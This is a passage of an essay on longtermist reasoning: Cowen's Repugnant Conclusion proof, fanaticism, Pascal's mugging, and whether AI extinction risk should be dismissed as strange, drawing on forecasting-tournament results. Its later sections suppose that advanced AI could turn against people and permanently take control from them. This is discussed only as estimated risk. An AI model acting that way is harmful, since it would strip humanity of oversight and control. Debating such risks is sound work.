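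According to the simulation argument, a giant future civilisation might use a small fraction of its computers to simulate periods like ours, just before people settle space. If it ran 999 simulations, only one in 1,000 of the people who seem to live in this period would really live in it, and the others could do little to protect the future that longtermists care about.

Cotra drew no firm conclusions from these arguments. She had ended up somewhere weirder than she was comfortable with, which gave her sympathy for people who had felt the same way one stop earlier. That sympathy seems right, because if she declines to act on the simulation argument without refuting it, she can hardly criticise a colleague for treating astronomical waste the same way. Her example doesn't give the colleague a reason to set astronomical waste aside, but the later arguments might, because they count against spending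 everything on existential risk. A longtermist who dismisses those arguments as strange is protecting a conclusion that other people dismiss for the same reason.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that you would want to put some money behind the astronomical waste argument, but that you don't want to ride to crazy town "with all of your capital". She did not conclude that the argument was false, and her remedy limits spending on it without settling how far to believe it. She was also concerned about the practical effect on Open Philanthropy, which was betting that careful, ambitious philanthropy could work. Longtermist projects offer little feedback and may show no results in the donor's lifetime, so spending everything on them might make the whole approach look like a failure.

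### Why it may be hard to get off

McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, doubted that people can choose where to get off the train to crazy town, and suggested that it might not stop along the way. Each conclusion seems to follow from the same starting point, weighing everyone's interests impartially against each other, so someone who accepts one conclusion and rejects the next may have no consistent reason.

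His case relies on a proof by the economist Tyler Cowen about the Repugnant Conclusion, a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The conclusion is that for any large population with excellent lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, showed that no moral theory can meet all four of these conditions:

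- It can rank any two outcomes.
- Total utility, the sum of everyone's wellbeing, counts for something.
- No single value can outweigh all the others merely because there is enough of it.
- Extra utility never becomes practically worthless, however much there already is.

Suppose society A scores 100 points for freedom, culture and everything else people value. Society B contains only people whose lives are barely worth living, and the first 100,000 of them add 40 points.

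| People in B | B's score if every life counts equally | B's score if each further 100,000 count half as much as the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 300,000 | 120 | 70 |
| 1 million | 400 | 79.9 |
| 10 million | 4,000 | just under 80 |

If every life counts equally, B overtakes A once it has more than 250,000 people, and utility has swamped everything else. If later lives count for less and less, B never reaches 80 points and A always wins. But then all the people after the first million add less than 0.08 points in total, so a tenth of a point of culture matters more than any number of further lives. With a slower decline, in which the second 100,000 people counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, B's score would still grow without limit and eventually overtake A's.

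Cowen argued that the problem extends far beyond population ethics. In one of his examples, if enough people exist, making everyone's chair slightly less comfortable is worse than torturing Prometheus for 200 million years. McLaughlin pointed out that the tiny amounts can also be probabilities, as in Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige you to hand a stranger your wallet.

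The philosopher Thomas Hurka devised a gamble that shows how fast this can go wrong. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies the expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore press every time they are offered the button. After ten presses, the expected value is about 1.22 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anything survives is about 0.12%, or one in 840. All of the expected value comes from that one case, in which the world is 1,024 times as good. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who was later imprisoned for defrauding his customers, said he would take a gamble like this.

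### The case for staying on

One response to Cowen is to let utility override other values. In ethics, fanaticism means ranking a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large value above a guaranteed modest value. According to a *Summary* of the main paper defending fanaticism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest objections to their own longtermism.

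*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, even to him, but he argues that refusing it on principle leads to worse absurdities.

Wilkinson's simplest argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better, and a very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and further steps can make it as small as you like. If every option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. To reject that conclusion, you have to say that at some step, no number of lives saved, however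 large, can make up for success becoming one-millionth less likely. Wilkinson conceded that some readers might accept this.

He thought his other arguments were harder to escape. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either rank some pair of gambles differently when all their prizes are multiplied by the same number, or say at some point that a chance of an astronomical prize is no better than an imperceptibly higher chance of a trivial one.

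Wilkinson's strangest argument is about ancient Egypt. A donor who cares about the total value in all of history doesn't know how good or bad life was for the Egyptians, and nothing she does will change it. Wilkinson showed that if her uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options can make the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even very cautious theories of choice then favour the long shot, so whether she should buy bednets can depend on her uncertainty about Egypt. In a companion case about the ancient Indus Valley, she knows that she would stop preferring the long shot after years of research, whatever it might reveal, but she has to prefer it until she does that research.

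These are serious drawbacks for anyone who wants a complete theory of how to rank gambles. But Wilkinson also dismissed the intuition against fanaticism, arguing that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cited, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. That is a good reason not to treat 1% as zero, but it is also a reason to distrust the intuitions that support his 14 million steps, most of which involve small probabilities too.

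The argument also takes the probabilities as given. A real donor has to estimate them, and if she relies on a clever argument in a field she cannot judge, she faces the problem Alexander describes. She could accept everything Wilkinson says about gambles and still doubt that this research has even the tiny chance of success its supporters claim.

### Exits

One way to avoid such conclusions, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is to cap how much utility can count. Someone who thinks the world already has 79 of a possible 80 points will refuse Hurka's gamble, because she could gain at most one point and might lose 79. But with a cap, the value of a life depends on how many other lives there are. Cowen noted that correcting a mistake in the census, or discovering intelligent aliens, could suddenly change how much large numbers of people are worth. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating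 variable-value population ethics*, examined such theories using plausible assumptions about how many people have lived and will live, and how well. They found that the theories have implications that should repel anyone who rejected the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

McLaughlin preferred to give up the first of Cowen's conditions. He was more than 60% confident that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare them in every case. Adding up costs and benefits would still be a useful model for many decisions, such as choosing between charities, but people would need judgement to see where it stops applying. In 1996 Cowen had called this "a surrender, not a solution", because the Repugnant Conclusion repels us only if we can compare the two societies. By 2022 he seems to have become more sympathetic to it. Interviewing MacAskill, he said that utilitarianism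 works for middle-sized questions such as rent control, but he doubted that any theory could rank everything. MacAskill replied that moral reasoning should be more ambitious.

Several of McLaughlin's commenters thought he had overlooked another solution. They said that most methods for combining the verdicts of several moral theories do not let the theory with the highest stakes determine the result. McLaughlin answered that these methods avoid the problem only by refusing to make some comparisons, which was his own proposal. One commenter replied that one method, variance voting, can rank every option in a finite list. However, adding a third option can reverse its ranking of the first two.

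Incommensurability makes it consistent to get off the train, but it doesn't determine where. A foundation still has to divide its money without a formula. McLaughlin accepted this, borrowing the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that it can be principled to insist on drawing a line even when there is no principled place to draw it.

Scott Alexander was blunter in *Book Review*, his Astral Codex Ten review of MacAskill's case for longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. He outlined a theory he might adopt if he had to, then wrote, in a line McLaughlin quotes, "I'm not sure I want to play the philosophy game." This resembles his 2013 policy on ancient history, but there he could rely on the archaeologists. Experts in ethics disagree about the basics, so someone who declines to play is left with whatever he already believed. He at least avoids pretending that he has refuted the argument, but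 a slaveholder could have declined in the same way and kept believing that slavery was acceptable.

### Diversification with guardrails

In June 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell tried to give such refusals a better justification. He wanted to keep people from being misled by anyone clever enough to make an argument they can't refute, without having them always defer to common sense. People who always did that would have gone along with slavery, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours were the first generation with no such blind spot.

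Chappell's answer to swamping is worldview diversification. He imagines each credible outlook as a subordinate agent with a budget roughly proportional to its credibility. An agent for shrimp or for the distant future then gets a share of the total budget but cannot take all of it. He defends this as a policy for fallible people and grants that an ideal reasoner might do better by maximising.

He admitted that the shares are partly arbitrary. They could depend only on how believable each outlook is, or also on the stakes it implies, but he knew of no good way to include the stakes without bringing swamping back. Cotra's fairness agreements, which move money to wherever it matters most under each worldview, illustrate the difficulty. They seem sensible, but not when applied to the beginning of time. Her limit of a quarter was a guess.

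One commenter thought the scheme unnecessary because each extra dollar in a field does less good than the last, which already gives donors who maximise a reason to spread their money. Another replied that almost all donors in effective altruism give too little for this to matter, and that diversification needs a different justification. The first commenter asked why, in that case, grantmakers support so many projects even within a single field, and noted that Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025 was only about 0.001% of the world economy.

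Cotra had already covered most of this in her interview. She thought diminishing returns explained why longtermists fund both AI safety and protection against pandemics. But longtermists think the future is roughly 10 to 30 orders of magnitude bigger than the present, so returns would have to fall by a similar factor before they preferred to help people alive today. They could also save the money and wait for a better opportunity. Diminishing returns might still lead a donor to split money between animals and people, because the claimed difference in stakes is smaller there.

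Budgets alone do not prevent fanatical acts, since even a small share could pay for a crime. Chappell therefore distinguished between speculation that widens our options and speculation that narrows them. He welcomed arguments that point out possible moral disasters that people have overlooked, such as the suffering of shrimp. But he would confine arguments to the philosophy seminar if they tend to close off options and expose us to catastrophe, such as arguments for double-or-nothing gambles with the world, assassination, or stealing to give to charity. He did not object to a cause merely because it was weird, but he took it as a serious warning if an action seemed atrocious.

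This is a clearer rule than "get off when it feels crazy", and it handles Hurka's button well. The reason for it is that people who calculate that breaking a basic moral rule would do more good are usually wrong, often because they wanted that answer, and they can't tell when they are the exception. Chappell argued that simply abandoning utilitarianism would not help, since most of its rivals also permit terrible acts when enough is at stake.

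The rule is weakest where common sense is itself corrupt. Chappell allows an exception when common sense would recognise one, as it does for lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The abolitionist in a slaveholding town is a hard case for Chappell, as for Goetz, because most of the neighbours would not have recognised an exception for hiding a runaway slave, though many people in Boston would have.

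## Whether strangeness counts against AI risk: Pascal's mugging and the forecasting record

The claim that advanced AI could kill everyone, or permanently take control of the world away from people, strikes many who hear it as absurd. A sceptic can turn Alexander's policy into a case for ignoring it:

1. The case for an AI catastrophe is a chain of plausible steps to a strange conclusion.
2. Most readers cannot check the steps.
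3. Chains of this kind usually end in a false conclusion.
4. So readers should keep their ordinary expectation that the world will carry on much as before.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell 2026) makes its case in a few steps. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will eventually arrive, with at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. It adds that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction, and concludes that this one deserves urgent research and precautions.

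Longer versions have more steps that could be wrong. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's remark that a long argument almost certainly contains some slight error. If a case has six steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 26% chance. At 60% a step, it has about 5%. So the first premise is a good reason not to be sure that a catastrophe is coming, but it brings the chance near zero only if some step is almost impossible.

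A commenter called fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence in a typical decade is far below 1%, and that recent progress doesn't raise it, because today's language models lack abilities that a general intelligence would need. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do, and the first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress than in a typical one, and that ours must be among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science. Lovelace could have expected progress to stall soon and still given a 1% chance that it wouldn't. Chappell's position is easier to defend because it requires only a 1% chance of superintelligence, whereas fergusq must be nearly certain that current methods won't lead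 to it.

The second premise is largely true, but it also counts against the sceptic, because a reader who cannot check the argument's steps cannot check the rebuttals either.

Sceptics appeal to history to support the third premise. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer describes the belief that we live on the edge of a great rupture as a constant of human life, and observes that everyone who predicted the end times thought they were the exception. Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but nobody would be here to count one that came true, so the record would look the same whether the planet was dangerous or safe. The record does show that people predict doom whether or not there is any danger, so the mere existence of such predictions is poor evidence of danger.

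Other comparisons support different conclusions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. In Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan compares AI developers with other engineers. While people who make sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines don't say their product might kill everyone, engineers who work on nuclear bombs and bioengineering do, and most people think their worry is reasonable.

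Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "the world will carry on much as before" does not specify a probability. Under Alexander's policy, someone who starts with a one-in-a-thousand estimate that everyone will die keeps that estimate, which amounts to eight million deaths on average.

In his 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander criticized the habit of rounding such chances to zero. In one example, a security guard hears noises at night, finds that it is always the wind, and stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "it's the wind" written on it would be just as accurate, and his employer pays him to catch the other 0.1%. If several experts all rely on the same rule, their agreement is not further evidence for it. This argument is in tension with Alexander's 2013 essay, though the guard is employed to check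 noises and an amateur has no similar duty to check Velikovsky's claims.

### Pascal's mugging

The sceptic may reply that multiplying a small chance by an enormous number of lives is a trick. The standard example is Yudkowsky's 2007 *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars.

Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in ten quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

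Pascal could have been more sceptical, but the mugger can always raise his offer:

| Days promised | Chance that the mugger delivers | Average value in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.01 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 million |

In the last row, Pascal finds the bigger promise 10,000 times harder to believe, but it is a trillion times bigger. A low prior protects him only if it falls at least as fast as the promises grow. Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual formal versions of Occam's razor do not guarantee this. They give a hypothesis a lower prior the longer its shortest description is, and some huge numbers have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The extra arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so the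 prior barely falls.

Alexander's likelihood ratio does not help here. Pascal can treat the mugger's word as no evidence at all, with a ratio of 1, and still hand over his wallet, because the prior alone is enough to make the calculation favor paying.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the prior should shrink with the number of people at stake, since very few people can decide the fate of so many. This blocks the mugging, but Yudkowsky objected that no evidence anyone could collect would overcome a penalty of one in 3↑↑↑3, even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed Pascal the victims.

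Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues instead that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of very unlikely events, and that this sometimes justifies treating it as zero. Pascal has no real grounds for choosing one in 10¹⁶ over one in 10²⁴, and the result depends on that choice. Brennan adds that at such odds Pascal would also have to consider every other far-fetched possibility, including some in which he is punished for paying.

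### Is AI risk a mugging?

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended an effective altruism conference and was alarmed that so much of it was about AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints excerpts from his account. He reported that a common answer to his doubts was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews replied that the same logic would oblige you to give $10 to a wizard who promised to save humanity with a spell.

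He also complained that people made the probabilities up. He did not believe anyone could tell whether a $1,000 gift to an AI safety charity would cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless.

Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶, Matthews's lower figure for the donation, is not a believable probability for anything of the kind. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI but, within a second, is sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. In the same scenario, the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row, and the next presidential election is a tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Alexander multiplied rough odds for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure. He also wrote that people who are allowed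 to add as many zeroes as they need can defend any opinion they already hold.

That rules out 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't protect against the wizard. If people can't honestly assign very small probabilities, he can just promise to save more lives. Alexander's better point was that the AI risk movement rarely used this argument and did not depend on it.

Brennan makes the same point with current figures. People who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, 20%, 50% or sometimes 99%. Brennan thinks those numbers are too high and would say perhaps 1%. But roughly 1% of people have red hair, Brennan argues, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss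 of human power, though worried people may have been more likely to reply.

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, proposed asking whether there are good enough reasons to find a speculative claim credible, which directs attention to the evidence rather than the size of the stakes. Made-up numbers do not automatically count as good reasons. He offered no formula, so hard cases are left to judgement, which evidence and argument can correct. The wizard fails this test because he offers nothing except his word. AI risk arguably passes, since people can study AI systems and argue about what they find.

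All these percentages are estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, whereas Matthews's numbers were for the chance that one donation prevents it. His objection is stronger when applied to the effect of a donation. A reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety restated the objection by saying that the risk may be substantial while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1% and that 10,000 people could together remove a tenth of it by working on it for their whole careers. Each career would then have, on average, a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives on average, not counting anyone not yet born. If a $1,000 donation pays for two of the roughly 10,000 working days in a career, it has about a 1 in 50 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe and saves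 about a sixth of a life on average.

To get from there down to 10⁻¹⁷, you have to think the whole field is two million times less effective. It could be, if the research is useless, and Fergusq believed something close to that, arguing that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist. But that is an ordinary disagreement about research, which evidence could settle.

Lewis (2022), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", argues that society routinely acts on risks of one in a million, such as those in aviation safety and asteroid defence. Voting is his most useful comparison. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country on average, and people don't regard voting for that reason as a case of Pascal's mugging.

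Unlike an AI researcher, a voter can use past elections to estimate how often the result is close, and a vote for one candidate never helps the other. Nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate a researcher's influence, and safety work could backfire, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. It is therefore reasonable to object that a researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is hard to estimate, and that the work might even make one more likely, but the small size of that chance is a poor objection.

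### What happened when forecasters argued about it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether months of argument could bring the views of sceptics and believers closer together. From June to October 2022, 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats worked through 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later with the other group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy.

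The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the overall results, and the institute later published the figures for AI. In these results, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
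| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, more so on distant questions where they would never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

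The tournament's weaknesses may explain some of the deadlock. About half the experts dropped out, and participants complained of slow comment threads and careless answers. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group may already have leaned towards alarm. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and participants may have been reluctant to stray far from that figure. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different examples. Experts with settled views are probably less suggestible, but nobody had tested this.

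The two groups agreed more about what to do. When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thus thought the strange claim unlikely but let it influence their choices quite a lot, whereas most people who discount claims for being strange do the reverse.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers (out of 172, counting each part of a question separately). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chances each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

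| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the same surge in language models drove all four.

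Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the danger seriously, recalled that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before. They were using a rule that almost always works. It also worked across all 38 questions, where an algorithm that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were too optimistic about green technology.

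The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is unsurprising, since the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about the near future. The results therefore don't show that people who underestimated AI's progress also underestimated its danger.

When the superforecasters assumed that AI matching or transforming human work would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction, to about 1%. Because AI has progressed faster than they expected, they should raise their overall estimate towards 1%, which is still a third of the AI experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about whether such AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

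Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why the sceptics should not wait to make this adjustment. A consistent person's present belief equals the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2040, and knows that if it does, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She should already put the risk at 5% or more. The danger may feel unreal to her now, but that is not evidence of safety if she expects to be frightened later by something she can already foresee.

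Matthews has since made such an adjustment in public, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026) that he had been obviously wrong to dismiss the subject in 2015. He had trusted that computer scientists, insurers and banks would be warning about AI if it were going to matter so much, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now listens to wild predictions from the people who were right, though he still doubts many of them.

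His retraction has limits, most of which he acknowledges. He was wrong about how important AI would become, but that doesn't settle how dangerous it is. He is no longer an outsider, because he now works for Coefficient Giving, the foundation that once employed Cotra. He also chose forecasters who had done well and only briefly mentioned the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

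### Which experts to follow

Alexander's policy is that people who cannot judge the arguments should believe the experts. Professors of ancient history agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, but experts on AI disagree with each other, and people also disagree about who the experts are.

Commenters on Chappell's January 2026 essay argued about this. David Mathers pointed out that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried, and that even well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun often expect human-level AI in about 20 years. He also gave some weight to the ambitions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though he expected them to exaggerate. Yarrow Bouchard replied that climate scientists deserve deference because they belong to a scientific community with reliable methods, and that years spent on a subject are not enough, since believers in UFOs have spent years on theirs too.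 Bouchard thought predictions of imminent general AI were closer to belief in UFOs, because someone who gives it a 2% chance this decade can never be proved wrong. Mathers answered that building a very capable machine, unlike religions, ESP and crystal healing, does not conflict with a scientific view of the world.

Because of this dispute, the policy's fifth step, starting from the experts' belief, gives a range rather than a single answer. Someone who follows the tournament's superforecasters should put the chance of extinction by AI this century at about 1 in 260, and someone who follows its AI experts should put it at about 1 in 33. Most people would refuse to board a plane with either chance of crashing, so neither group's estimate supports treating the claim as absurd.

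AI risk still sounds absurd to many people. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (posting as mostlysignssomeportents, April 2026) said that AI is not intelligent and that worrying about it becoming so is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". Chappell complained in January that fellow philosophers still confidently dismissed the risk. Yet fergusq, arguing against him the same month, thought the risk needed no more attention because the major AI companies and even some governments already took it very seriously, whereas in 2015 the objection was that no serious institution cared.

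That change is weak evidence that the claim is true. AI has improved greatly and attracted a lot of money, and both would have made people talk about its dangers whether or not it will threaten humanity's survival. If wider acceptance was 90% likely given a serious danger and 75% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Much of that acceptance is also a response to AI's progress, which a careful reader has already taken into account. The silence of banks and insurers in 2015 was likewise weaker evidence of safety than Matthews thought, because most of them had never looked into the question.
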